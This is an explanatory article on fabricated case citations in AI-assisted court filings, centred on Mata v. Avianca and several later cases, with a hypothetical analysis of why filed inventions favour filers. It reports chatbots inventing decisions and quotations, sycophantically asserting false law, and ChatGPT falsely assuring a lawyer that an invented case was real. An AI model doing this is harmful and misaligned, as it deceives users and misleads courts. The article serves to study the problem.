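# Fabricated supporting citations in AI-assisted legal filings

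## What is a fabricated supporting citation, and how does it differ from ordinary advocacy?

A fabricated supporting citation is a reference in a court filing to a legal authority that does not exist, which the filer cites to support an argument. Legal authorities include court decisions, statutes and rules. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) that such citations were rare until lawyers and people without lawyers began drafting filings with large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. In the landmark case *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in 2023 for relying on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) that by 23 November 2026 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases with hallucinated material across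 the United States and dozens of other countries.

An invented case matters so much because courts in common-law countries, such as the United States and England, follow earlier decisions. A statute rarely settles every dispute that arises under it, and when a judge fills a gap, the ruling gives the next judge a reason, and sometimes an obligation, to rule the same way. For example, a federal trial court in Manhattan must follow the US Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from New York. It may learn from the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, but it is free to disagree. Lawyers call a decision that a court must follow "controlling" and one that it may only learn from "persuasive".

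A lawyer's own opinion of the law has no legal authority, so a legal brief largely argues that other judges have already accepted the point, or something close to it. The citation lets the judge and the opposing side find and read the earlier decision. In Liu and colleagues' view, a lawyer who fabricates a citation or misrepresents a cited case's contents is pointing to made-up law to win.

### How to read a citation

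The *Mata* brief cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019).

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd. | The parties to the dispute |
| 925 | The volume |
| F.3d | The reporter, meaning the series of law books: here the Federal Reporter, third series, which prints decisions of the federal courts of appeals |
| 1339 | The page on which the decision begins |
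| 11th Cir. | The court: the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit |
| 2019 | The year of the decision |

Often a second page number, called a pinpoint reference or "pincite," follows the first. For example, "174 F.3d 366, 371–72" refers to pages 371 and 372 of a decision that begins on page 366. Many decisions never appear in a printed reporter, so lawyers cite them by a database number instead. "2019 WL 4639462" identifies a 2019 document in Westlaw, a subscription research service.

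Anyone with access to the books or databases can check each part of a citation, and the parts have to agree with one another. Those in the *Varghese* citation did not. Judge P. Kevin Castel, who decided *Mata*, looked up the reference and reported in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that the cited page falls within *J.D. v. Azar*, a different appeals court's decision that begins on page 1291 of the same volume. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that no party named Varghese had appeared there since the court's electronic filing system began in 2010. The docket number, which is the court's file number for a case, belonged to a different appeal.

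A reader who does not open volume 925 has no reason to suspect any of this, because the reporter and court are real and the volume number is plausible for the year.

### Five ways a citation can be wrong

An invented case is only one kind of citation error. Liu and colleagues at Princeton University used court filings to sort citation errors into five types, to prepare for testing software that checks citations.

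- A non-existent citation corresponds to no real case. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a federal case in Nevada, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such decision.
- A case name mismatch joins the name of one case to the reference of another. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, the plaintiff's attorney cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* as a Pennsylvania decision at 2019 WL 1396975. That number leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, from a federal court in New York.
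- An incorrect pincite names the right case but the wrong page. For their test, Liu and colleagues made one by changing "830 F.3d at 514" to "830 F.3d at 511".
- A verbatim misquote, or false quotation, puts words in quotation marks that the cited decision does not contain. A plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software* quoted the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991) on the power of courts "to police themselves". The quoted sentence is not in the decision.
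- Content misrepresentation, or a misdescribed authority, is a real case cited for something it does not hold. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, the defendant's attorney wrote that a Pennsylvania court in *Blackwell v. Eskin* had required plaintiffs to show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. *Blackwell* contains no such discussion.

Some of these errors help the filer more than others. A wrong page number wastes the judge's time but usually helps nobody. The *Chambers* misquote is odd because the real case is a leading decision on courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct, so the plaintiff could have quoted it accurately to make much the same point. The *Blackwell* error is more serious because it gave the attorney an extra authority. Liu and colleagues consider misrepresented content the error most likely to distort the outcome of a case. A judge who looks up the citation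 will find a real decision under the right name, and only a careful reading will show that it does not support the argument.

The categories also overlap. A single citation can have both a mismatched name and a false quotation, and some inventions could fit either of two categories. The *Mata* lawyers submitted a decision called *Petersen v. Iran Air*, at 905 F. Supp. 2d 121. No such case exists, but Castel found that a real one, *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, begins on that page. The citation could be classed as non-existent or as having a mismatched name, though for most purposes the distinction hardly matters. When Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT models invent cases, they counted a citation as hallucinated if it matched no real case or if its name and reference disagreed.

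Fabricated citations seem to be the most common error that courts catch. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that the vendor LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 documented errors and found that 53% were fabricated citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. These figures are rough and probably understate misrepresentation, because a case that nobody can find is much easier to notice than a real case described wrongly.

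The Princeton taxonomy leaves out one further error, which is citing a real case that a later court has overturned or set aside. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists this error separately from fake and misstated cases, and according to Pfefferkorn, Charlotin's database also has a class for it. Lawyers were doing this, by mistake or on purpose, well before language models. Castel mentions a 1993 case in which a New York judge admonished an attorney for not disclosing that a higher court had vacated the only decision supporting his argument.

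### What an advocate may and may not do

Lawyers are supposed to be one-sided, so one-sidedness is not the trouble with these filings. The official comment on Nebraska's rule about honesty towards courts, published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, states that a lawyer need not give "a disinterested exposition of the law". A comment on the equivalent Texas rules, in the University of Houston's *III. Advocate*, adds that a position is not frivolous merely because the lawyer believes it may not prevail. A lawyer may search only for helpful cases, put the best ones first, and argue a point that will probably lose.

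The limits come from two sets of rules. One is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs papers filed in federal civil cases. Under Rule 11(b)(2), whoever presents a paper to the court certifies that its legal contentions are "warranted by existing law" or by a "nonfrivolous argument" for changing the law or making new law. They certify this to the best of their knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Someone who honestly believes in a citation but never tried to look it up has not made the inquiry the rule requires.

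The certification covers both lawyers and people who represent themselves. It continues after filing, because the rule extends to "later advocating" a paper already before the court. According to the copy of the rule published by EDRM, a judge who gives notice and a chance to respond, and then finds a violation, may sanction the attorney, the law firm or the party.

Lawyers can make many bad arguments without violating Rule 11. Judge Castel collected earlier rulings on this point before imposing sanctions. A statement of law does not violate Rule 11(b)(2) merely because it is incorrect, and a long-shot theory does not necessarily violate it either. A contention is frivolous when it has no chance of success and there is no reasonable argument for extending, modifying or reversing existing law.

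A lawyer may even argue against a controlling decision. In *Hunter v. Earthgrains Co. Bakery*, a trial court sanctioned a lawyer for contradicting binding precedent in her circuit, but the appeals court reversed. According to Lexplug's study guide to the case, the appeals judges reasoned that her position was a legitimate argument for changing the law because most other circuits agreed with it. The Supreme Court later adopted much of her position.

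Unlike a long-shot argument of this kind, a fabricated citation misleads the judge about what the law currently is. Suppose a tenant sues her landlord two days after the legal deadline because she was in hospital, and no court in her state has ever excused a late claim for that reason. Her lawyer can admit this, cite real decisions that excused delay for other reasons, and argue by analogy that the court should be the first to excuse this one. The argument may well fail, but the judge knows what the law is and what the lawyer is asking for. If the lawyer instead cites an invented decision that excused a hospital patient, a request to make new law looks like a request to follow existing law, which is far easier to grant.

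Castel made the same distinction, writing that a fake opinion "is not 'existing law'" and that citing one gives no legitimate ground for changing the law.

The other limit is the duty of candour, a lawyer's duty of honesty towards the court. It is set out in the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rule 3.3, on which states base their own binding rules. A lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of law to a court, and must correct any material one already made. Misdescribing a real case can breach this duty. Castel cites an appeals court that admonished an attorney for using ellipses so freely that they changed what a decision held.

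Under Model Rule 3.3(a)(2), candour also requires lawyers to disclose controlling authority that is directly adverse to their own client, even when the opposing lawyer has missed it, as the ABA Journal explains in *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority*. If the highest court in the tenant's state had ruled that illness never excuses a late claim, her lawyer would have to say so, but could then argue that her case is different or that the ruling was wrong. The duty covers only authority that the lawyer knows about, and the North Carolina State Bar's *2018 formal ethics opinion 2* (2018) confines it to authority that controls the court hearing the case.

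That last condition matters for AI-assisted work. A lawyer who asks a chatbot only for favourable cases may never learn of the unfavourable ones, and will then have nothing to disclose. A lawyer who believes that an invented case is real has not knowingly misstated the law, at least until somebody points out the problem. Rule 11 closes much of this gap by requiring reasonable inquiry. It also matters more than the rules of professional conduct for people without lawyers, since those rules do not bind them. ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing professional duties to generative AI.

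### Hallucination, sycophancy and advocacy mode

Two terms from AI research, hallucination and sycophancy, help describe what the model contributes. A hallucination is false content that a language model presents as fact. Legal writers use the word broadly. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* typically lists fake citations, but it also includes other false material generated by AI tools. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour what the user believes or wants over what is true. The legal press has begun to treat it as a separate problem. Ott (2026), for example, assumes in *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* that every lawyer has already heard about the fake cases.

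Hallucination and sycophancy can occur separately. Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks a chatbot whether any court has excused a late claim because of illness, and the chatbot invents a decision in which the court refused. This is a hallucination but hardly sycophancy, since it hurts the person asking. Now suppose the lawyer asks whether the argument is good, and the chatbot calls it excellent, cites two real decisions in its favour and omits a controlling decision against it. That answer may be sycophantic even though every citation is genuine.

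A fabricated supporting citation can involve invention by the model, sycophancy, or both. If the model invents a helpful decision because the user plainly wants one, the citation involves both. If the user pastes in a fake citation from elsewhere and the model builds an argument on it without objection, the model has been sycophantic but has not invented the citation.

A lawyer who types "give me cases that excuse a late claim for illness" has asked only for cases that support one side. Any case the model invents in reply will therefore favour the lawyer, even if the model has no tendency to please people. The fact that a single fabricated citation supports the lawyer does not show whether sycophancy produced it.

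A lawyer who makes such a request is using the model in advocacy mode, that is, to argue one side rather than to find out what the law is. This is a way of using the tool, not a technical setting, and neither Rule 11 nor the duty of candour forbids it. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. Lawyers have always run one-sided searches in conventional case databases. When such a search finds nothing, the lawyer learns that they may have to present the argument to the court as a request for new law. If a model answers the same search with an invented case, the case hides that possible need for new law from the lawyer and then from the judge.

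## What did the lawyer in Mata v. Avianca ask ChatGPT for?

Steven Schwartz, the New York lawyer who did the research in *Mata*, asked ChatGPT to argue his client's side and then to supply cases that supported it. He later gave the court a record of his prompts and ChatGPT's replies, which Judge Castel quoted from in his findings of fact.

### The rule Schwartz needed

Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart struck his knee during an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, an international treaty, gives passengers two years to sue over such injuries. Mata first sued in July 2020, within the limit, but Avianca had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing triggers an "automatic stay", which halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company. After Avianca came out of bankruptcy, the two sides agreed to drop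 the first suit, and Mata filed a new one on 2 February 2022, about five months after the two-year limit had passed.

Avianca moved the new suit from state to federal court and asked Castel to dismiss it as filed too late. To save the suit, Schwartz needed to show that the bankruptcy had "tolled," or paused, the time limit. His fallback argument was that New York's three-year limit for negligence claims applied instead of the treaty's.

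A real decision, *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al* (2014), had rejected the bankruptcy argument. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York dismissed a late claim by an American Airlines passenger who argued that the airline's bankruptcy had extended his time to sue. Castel explained in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), his opinion dismissing the suit, that the *Ireland* judge relied on *Fishman v. Delta Air Lines*, a 1998 Second Circuit decision. *Fishman* concerned the Warsaw Convention, which had a nearly identical two-year limit and was later replaced by the Montreal Convention. The appeals court treated that limit as a condition of having a claim at all, and courts often refuse to pause such limits.

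*Ireland* came from another trial court and *Fishman* interpreted a different treaty, so Schwartz was free to acknowledge both and argue for an exception, but the brief he wrote mentions neither.

### The search that failed

Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, mostly in state courts, and had no experience with the Montreal Convention. His firm did not subscribe to Westlaw or LexisNexis. It used a cheaper legal research service called Fastcase, where he tried to search federal cases but could not. *Memorandum of Law*, by his lawyers Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger (2023), attributes this to a billing error that had switched off the firm's access to the federal database. He therefore learned very little from the failed search about whether a helpful case existed.

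Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from his family and the press, and testified that he assumed it was "like a super search engine". In a sworn statement he wrote that he had used it to "supplement" his legal research. When Castel asked what other research it had supplemented, Schwartz could point only to Fastcase, where he had confirmed two of the cases ChatGPT gave him. He conceded that ChatGPT had been his "last resort". Castel called the sworn statement misleading.

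### The prompts, in order

In his first prompt, Schwartz told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Montreal Convention. A statute of limitations is a legal time limit for suing.

ChatGPT's reply began with general descriptions of the treaty, time limits and the bankruptcy stay. It then cautioned that the answer depended on the law of the country where the plaintiff sued, before stating that a bankruptcy filing does toll the treaty's time limit. It cited no cases. The caveat was itself misleading because, as Castel noted, courts have generally held that the treaty is meant to make the time limit uniform across countries.

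Schwartz then asked ChatGPT to "provide case law in support" of the same proposition. According to Maulsby and colleagues, ChatGPT replied that several US courts had accepted it, and listed three examples with citations, summaries and long, favourable quotations.

The lawyer went on to type "show me specific holdings in federal cases" where an airline's bankruptcy had tolled the limit, then "show me more cases", and then "give me some cases" in which the treaty had allowed tolling because of bankruptcy. He also asked to read individual decisions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* quotes his request to see the court's opinion in *Varghese*, along with the start and end of the reply, "Certainly!" and "I hope that helps!" In between, ChatGPT gave what it presented as a brief excerpt. It responded to similar requests with excerpts from two more invented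 decisions, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* and *Miller v. United Airlines*.

Castel made a short finding about this sequence. When Schwartz directed ChatGPT to provide cases, he wrote, "the chatbot complied by making them up."

Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to argue for one answer, although his lawyers said he had started with "a broad question about tolling" and then narrowed it, as one would with an ordinary database. Judge Castel seems to have noticed the difference. According to live notes of the June 2023 hearing by the news site Inner City Press, Schwartz said he had asked ChatGPT for its analysis, and Castel asked whether he had asked what the law was "or only for a case to support you". The notes record no answer, because Castel went straight on to ask whether Schwartz cited cases without reading them.

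### What the prompts can and cannot prove

ChatGPT first misstated the law in reply to a prompt that asked for an argument but not for citations. It invented cases when Schwartz later asked for them, and those cases gave false support to the rule it had already asserted.

Schwartz asked only for cases on Mata's side, so the fact that the cases favoured Mata does not show that ChatGPT invented them to please him. A neutral question would have been more informative, such as "Does an airline's bankruptcy extend the Montreal Convention's time limit? Cite cases." ChatGPT might have described *Ireland* correctly, or it might have invented a decision *against* tolling. An invented decision against tolling would suggest that the request for citations led to the fabrication, and that the request for support only affected which side the invented case favoured. Castel quotes no neutral prompt that would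 allow this comparison.

The first prompt was as one-sided as the later ones, but it did not ask for cases, and ChatGPT gave none. This is weak evidence that asking for citations mattered. The later prompts also followed a reply that had already declared the rule to be the law, so ChatGPT was continuing a conversation in which the point looked settled. The same prompts might have produced something different on another day, and one conversation with a chatbot from early 2023 can't establish how often such requests go wrong.

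The later prompts also left little room for the answer Schwartz most needed, because "Give me some cases" assumes that some exist. *Ireland* had described the few decisions under the Montreal Convention as treating the point as fairly well settled against tolling, so an accurate reply would probably have been that ChatGPT had found none. The prompts alone cannot explain why a language model tends to fill such a request anyway, which depends on how it generates text.

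### How Varghese answers the request

Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief filed on 1 March 2023, because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. *Affirmation in Opposition* (LoDuca, 2023) introduces *Varghese* as a decision that "specifically addresses" the effect of a bankruptcy stay under the Montreal Convention, and then quotes it at length.

The quotation contains everything the argument required. Passengers who lost in the trial court because they sued too late argue on appeal that a bankruptcy paused the time limit, and the court replies, "We agree." It cites the section of the Bankruptcy Code that creates the automatic stay. It then says it has already allowed tolling under the Warsaw Convention, in *Zicherman*, and adds, "We see no reason why the same rule should not apply". The real judge in *Ireland* had used much the same phrase to reach the opposite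 result, seeing "no reason to depart from this rule in the case of a bankruptcy stay".

The quotation from *Zicherman* fits Mata even more closely. In it, Korean Air goes bankrupt and passengers sue a week after a court lifts the stay, "within three years of the accident but after the expiration of the limitations period", which was Mata's position. The prompts that Castel quotes do not contain those facts, so either Schwartz supplied them in another prompt or the match is a coincidence.

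A careful reader of the brief could still have noticed the problem. The invented *Zicherman* court agrees with the trial court that the passengers sued in time, so the passengers are appealing a ruling they won. A few lines later, they argue that the treaty forbids tolling, which would defeat their own claim. LoDuca missed this. He told Castel that he had reviewed the brief for flow and major grammatical errors, and he had read none of the cases.

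### How Varghese fails as an opinion

Avianca's lawyers could not find most of the cases and told the court so on 15 March. Above the Law (2023) reports that their firm specialised in aviation law, could tell the decisions were not real, and suspected a chatbot. In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of the cases. Schwartz printed two real cases from Fastcase and went back to ChatGPT for six others, including *Varghese*.

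The copy of *Varghese* ran to six pages and stopped without a conclusion. It had a caption, a docket number and the names of three real judges, though one of them belonged to a different appeals court. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The case begins as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. Anish responds to the dismissal of his suit by filing for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a debtor's property is sold to pay creditors. Later, without explanation, he is in Chapter 13, which is for people repaying their debts under a plan. The airline is also bankrupt, in China.

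The confusion over who is bankrupt matters because the automatic stay halts suits *against* the debtor. Mata therefore needed a case about an airline's bankruptcy. A passenger's own bankruptcy would help him little, especially one that began only after a court had dismissed the suit.

The citations inside *Varghese* were no better. The table gives some of those that Castel checked.

| Authority cited in *Varghese* | What Castel found |
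|---|---|
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | No such decision. A real Supreme Court case with this name concerns damages for a relative's death and does not discuss the bankruptcy stay. |
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | No such decision. *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* is at that page. |
| *Zaunbrecher v. Transocean Offshore Deepwater Drilling*, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | No such decision. The page falls within *Witt v. Metropolitan Life*. |
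| *In re Rimstat*, 212 F.3d 1039 (7th Cir. 2000) | A real case, about Rule 11 sanctions for attorney misconduct. |
| *Begier v. I.R.S.*, 496 U.S. 53 (1990) | A real case, about whether a bankruptcy trustee may recover payments made to the tax authority. |
| *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, 525 U.S. 155 (1999) | A real case, but the words that *Varghese* quotes from it are not there. |

Castel's *Order to Show Cause* (2023), which required LoDuca to explain why the court should not penalise him, notes that each of the first three citations leads to a different, real case from the Eleventh Circuit and the year given. ChatGPT had produced a volume, page, court and year that matched one another, but attached them to a decision that did not exist.

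The invented *Zicherman* in turn cites *Miller*, which applies a treaty on international flights to the 1991 crash of a United Airlines flight from Denver to Colorado Springs. *Miller* relies on a 1992 United bankruptcy that Castel found no public record of. So the brief's support for tolling consisted of one invented case that relied on a second, which relied partly on a third.

The brief cites the other four invented decisions in its fallback argument about state law, to show that state courts may hear claims under the treaty. These four look cruder. *Martinez v. Delta Airlines* and *Estate of Durden v. KLM* both involve a flight from Amsterdam to Atlanta. The brief's summaries of *Shaboon v. Egyptair* and *Petersen v. Iran Air* share a long sentence almost word for word, with Illinois changed to Washington. Castel explained that the four cases would not have helped Mata even if they were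 real, because a state court's power to hear a federal claim does not replace federal law with state law.

The brief cites *Petersen* as holding that state courts share jurisdiction over these claims, and ChatGPT had supplied a summary that supported this point. But the copy of the opinion that ChatGPT later generated rejects as "unavailing" an argument that "the state courts of Washington have concurrent jurisdiction". Castel quoted that sentence because the opinion's supposed author sat in the District of Columbia, not Washington state. The sentence also undermines the point for which Schwartz had cited the case.

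### When did Schwartz ask whether Varghese was real?

Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and ChatGPT answered that it was. When he asked for its source, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He also asked whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT gave him a similar assurance.

The date of this exchange became a serious issue. If Schwartz asked before filing, he had at least tried to check the case, however badly, and the false assurance helps explain why he went ahead. If he asked afterwards, the assurance could not have influenced his decision to file.

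In his sworn statement of 25 May, Schwartz included undated screenshots of the exchange and said that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content". Castel thought this strongly suggested that Schwartz had asked before the March brief or before the April copies. On 6 June, Schwartz instead said that he had asked only after the order to show cause of 4 May, when he already suspected that the case was fake, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT had no regard for the truth.

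The memorandum from his own lawyers, filed the same day, contains both versions. In its account of the facts, Maulsby and colleagues put the questions after the May order and explain that Schwartz wanted to show how far ChatGPT would go to mislead him. In the argument, they cite the same assurance as evidence of his good faith, and add that "at the time" he saw no need to doubt it. The two are hard to reconcile. (The first version of the memorandum also listed three of the fake cases in its table of authorities, which the lawyers promptly corrected and Castel accepted as an innocent mistake.)

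Castel did not settle on a date, but he found that the "shifting and contradictory explanations" damaged Schwartz's credibility and supported a finding of bad faith. Whatever the date, Schwartz had better evidence than ChatGPT's word. He admitted at the hearing that he had looked for the full *Varghese* decision and could not find it. His answer left it unclear whether he had looked before the March brief or only before the April copies, but he did not tell the court in either case. He testified that he had supposed the case might be unpublished or hard to get, and "just never thought it could be made up." That belief is hard to reconcile with the case's citation to the Federal Reporter, which any law library can supply.

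### The dismissal and the penalty

On 22 June 2023 Castel issued two opinions. In one, he dismissed Mata's suit. He found the reasoning in *Ireland* persuasive, held that the bankruptcy had not paused the two-year limit, and rejected the fallback argument because the treaty overrides state law.

In the other, he imposed a single penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm, for which all three were liable. Penalties in some later cases were larger. Castel took into account that the lawyers had not acted for financial gain, had no history of discipline, and had already suffered a lot of publicity. He was more troubled by what they did after Avianca questioned the cases than by the original brief. Had they admitted the problem in March or April, he wrote, the record "would look quite different". Instead they filed the copies, and LoDuca got extra time by telling the court that he was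 on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away.

Castel also ordered them to send his opinion to Mata and to every judge credited with writing one of the fake decisions. He did not require an apology, reasoning that "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology." According to Law360's case page *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2022), the two lawyers still apologised to their client and seven judges that July.

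## Do invented authorities favour the party that files them, and what does that prove?

In the best-documented cases, invented authorities do favour the party that filed them. This is limited evidence about the AI tool, because people choose which of a chatbot's citations to file and have little reason to pick one that hurts them. In *Mata*, real decisions went against the lawyer's argument and the invented ones supported it, but in other cases the tool invented citations for settled points of law, where genuine ones were easy to find.

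### Inventions that filled a gap

An Australian appeal from May 2023, *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, resembles *Mata*. Nash, who had no lawyer, argued that the Court of Appeal of Western Australia could transfer state criminal proceedings to a court in another state. The judges found no legal basis for such a transfer and said the authorities he cited for it were fictitious. Charlotin includes the case in his database, although the judges said only that Nash may have had help from a program such as ChatGPT.

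The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case* reprints much of what the Second Circuit wrote about Jae Lee, Park's lawyer, in *Park v. Kim* (2024). Lee wanted a case on how to calculate compensation for an injured worker who has no income records for the previous year. She thought it "uncontroversial" that the minimum wage should apply, and told the judges that she had spent considerable time searching for a case that said so, without success.

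Lee then asked ChatGPT, which she had found reliable before, for instance when she needed to find a key for a piece of antique furniture. It suggested *Matter of Bourguignon v. Coordinated Behavioral Health Services*, supposedly a 2014 decision of a New York appeals court. She cited only two court decisions in her reply brief, and this was one of them. When the judges could not find it and ordered her to supply a copy, she admitted that she couldn't.

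Lee's account of her search deserves some caution, because she was explaining herself to judges who could refer her for discipline. If it is accurate, she probably found nothing either because the point was so obvious that nobody had needed a court to decide it, or because it was not the law. Either way, she could have told the judges she had found no case and argued the point from the statute or common sense.

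Lee said in her defence that she had not cited "any specific reasoning or decision" from *Bourguignon*, so she used the case only to show that some court had accepted her point, which an invented case cannot do. The Second Circuit referred her to its disciplinary panel. According to Midpage's *Park v. Kim*, the court also upheld the dismissal of Park's suit, which the trial judge had thrown out because Park disobeyed orders to hand over evidence.

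### Inventions where real support existed

Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former personal lawyer, also needed supporting cases, but his were easy to find. He had pleaded guilty to tax evasion, lying to Congress and other crimes. In November 2023 he made his fourth request to a federal court in Manhattan for an early end to his supervised release, the period of monitoring that follows a federal prison sentence.

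*Opinion and Order* (Furman, 2024), the ruling on Cohen's request, describes how the invented cases got into the motion. Danya Perry, a lawyer who later represented Cohen, read a draft and suggested citing a few cases granting early termination. Cohen got some from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and emailed them with summaries to his lawyer, David Schwartz (not the Steven Schwartz of *Mata*). Cohen said he had thought Bard was a "super-charged search engine", and the *Mata* lawyer described ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

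The motion cited three cases that do not exist: *United States v. Figueroa-Florez*, *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Amato*. In each, the Second Circuit had supposedly upheld a trial judge's decision to end someone's supervised release early. David Schwartz had not checked them because he believed they came from Perry, whose reputation he trusted. Judge Furman called this negligent, perhaps grossly so, but found no bad faith and imposed no penalty.

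*Cohen* is a weak example of a chatbot supplying support that the real law lacked. The three invented cases matched the request exactly, but Furman noted that they appeared to stand for "an uncontroversial proposition", namely that trial judges have sometimes granted early termination. Perry cited many real cases for that proposition in her reply.

Perry (2023) added in a letter to the judge, *United States v. Michael Cohen*, that Cohen had already given his lawyer, David Schwartz, a real example. That June, Cohen had emailed him a request for early release by someone Cohen knew. A judge of the same court had granted the request in April, but the motion left it out.

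An invented case that the Second Circuit had supposedly affirmed would have carried more weight than the real cases Perry substituted. The real cases showed that "numerous courts in this District" had granted early termination, but those decisions came from trial judges of the same rank as Furman.

Bard had supplied false support for a point that Cohen could easily have proved, but better citations would probably not have changed the outcome. Judge Furman denied the motion because Cohen had recently testified that he lied under oath when he pleaded guilty to tax evasion. Furman wrote that the fake citations played no part in that decision.

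*Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a case about a fire, provides better evidence because the court recorded some of the prompts. Rudwin Ayala, a lawyer at Morgan & Morgan, had drafted several motions in limine, which ask a judge to decide before trial whether the jury may hear certain evidence. He uploaded the draft to MX2.law, apparently his firm's in-house AI platform, and asked it to add case law. Eight of the nine cases cited in the filing did not exist, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025).

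In the first recorded prompt, Ayala asked for federal cases from Wyoming "setting forth requirements for motions in limine". In another, Ayala wrote, "add more case law regarding motions in limine". Neither request was for anything the other side was likely to dispute, since both sides in a lawsuit file such motions under the same rules. Ayala also made a more one-sided request, for a paragraph arguing that the jury should hear nothing about a discarded cigarette starting the fire, along with case law "to support exclusion of this type of evidence". The order does not quote Ayala's other, similar requests for more cases.

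Real authority on the general point is easy to find. The Wyoming Chancery Court (2026), a state court, explained the purpose of a motion in limine in one sentence and cited two real Wyoming decisions for it. Those would not quite have met Ayala's request, because he wanted federal cases from Wyoming, which are a smaller set. But he seems to have had the means to find those too, since the federal court observed that his other filings in the case appeared to cite real decisions, many with Westlaw numbers.

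The order does not match each invented case to a prompt. If at least one of the eight came from the requests about the general rules, the tool invented authority on a point where neither side needed an advantage. The prompts were not entirely neutral, since Ayala had uploaded a draft that showed which side he was on. Still, this is some of the best evidence from a court record that a tool can invent support for a legal argument that isn't weak.

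The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal case in Alabama, also had ample resources. Artigliere (2025), in *When AI Policies Fail*, a retired judge's commentary, reports that their firm, Butler Snow, had received over $40 million from the client since 2020 and had an AI committee and written AI policies. Halgren, in *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track*, counts five citations fabricated by ChatGPT in two motions. One motion asked for permission to question the plaintiff under oath before trial, and the other asked the judge to compel discovery, the exchange of evidence between the two sides. Matthew Reeves, a partner at the firm, told the judge that the fake citations came from his use of ChatGPT, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*.

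Lawyers routinely file such motions, and the rules behind them are mostly familiar. Real support may still not have existed for every point the five citations were meant to back, so *Johnson* is weaker evidence here than *Cohen* or *Wadsworth*. But the case makes it hard to blame invented authority only on desperate arguments or on lawyers who cannot afford a proper database.

### Why the filings would look one-sided anyway

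Suppose many people ask a chatbot neutral questions about the law, and it invents 1,000 decisions in its answers, half of which happen to help the person asking while the rest hurt. If people cite one in five of the helpful decisions in court filings and none of the harmful ones, judges will see 100 invented decisions, all favouring the filer, even though the chatbot had no tendency to favour anyone.

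Suppose instead that 900 of the chatbot's 1,000 inventions help the user and 100 hurt. If people choose what to file in the same way, judges will see 180 invented decisions, again all favouring the filer. The total is higher, but greater chatbot use could just as well have raised it. Nobody knows how many inventions people received and never filed.

Some people file decisions without reading them, so the table also covers the case where one in 50 of the unhelpful inventions gets filed.

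| | Even-handed chatbot | Chatbot that leans towards the user |
|---|---|---|
| Invented decisions that help the user | 500 | 900 |
| Invented decisions that hurt the user | 500 | 100 |
| Helpful ones filed (one in five) | 100 | 180 |
| Share of filed inventions that help, if users file no unhelpful ones | 100% | 100% |
| Unhelpful ones filed, if one in 50 gets through | 10 | 2 |
| Share of filed inventions that help, if one in 50 gets through | 91% | 99% |

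The general relationship is a simple multiplication:

helpful ÷ unhelpful, among filed inventions = (helpful ÷ unhelpful, among all inventions) × (share of helpful ones filed ÷ share of unhelpful ones filed)

In the careless version, people are ten times as likely to file a helpful invention as an unhelpful one. With an even-handed chatbot, they file 10 helpful inventions for each unhelpful one (1 × 10). With a chatbot that produces nine helpful inventions for each unhelpful one, they file 90 (9 × 10). Court records can at best reveal the ratio among filed inventions. A ratio of 90 to 1 might mean that the chatbot produces more helpful inventions than unhelpful ones, or that it is even-handed and its users file very selectively.

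These numbers are hypothetical, but filers do choose among the citations a chatbot gives them. Perry told Judge Furman that Bard had produced the three citations "and many others" that did not go into the motion. She did not say whether the others were also invented, or whether any of them went against Cohen. *Cohen* would be a clear example of selection if some of them were decisions refusing early termination, but selection would explain much less if all of them granted it.

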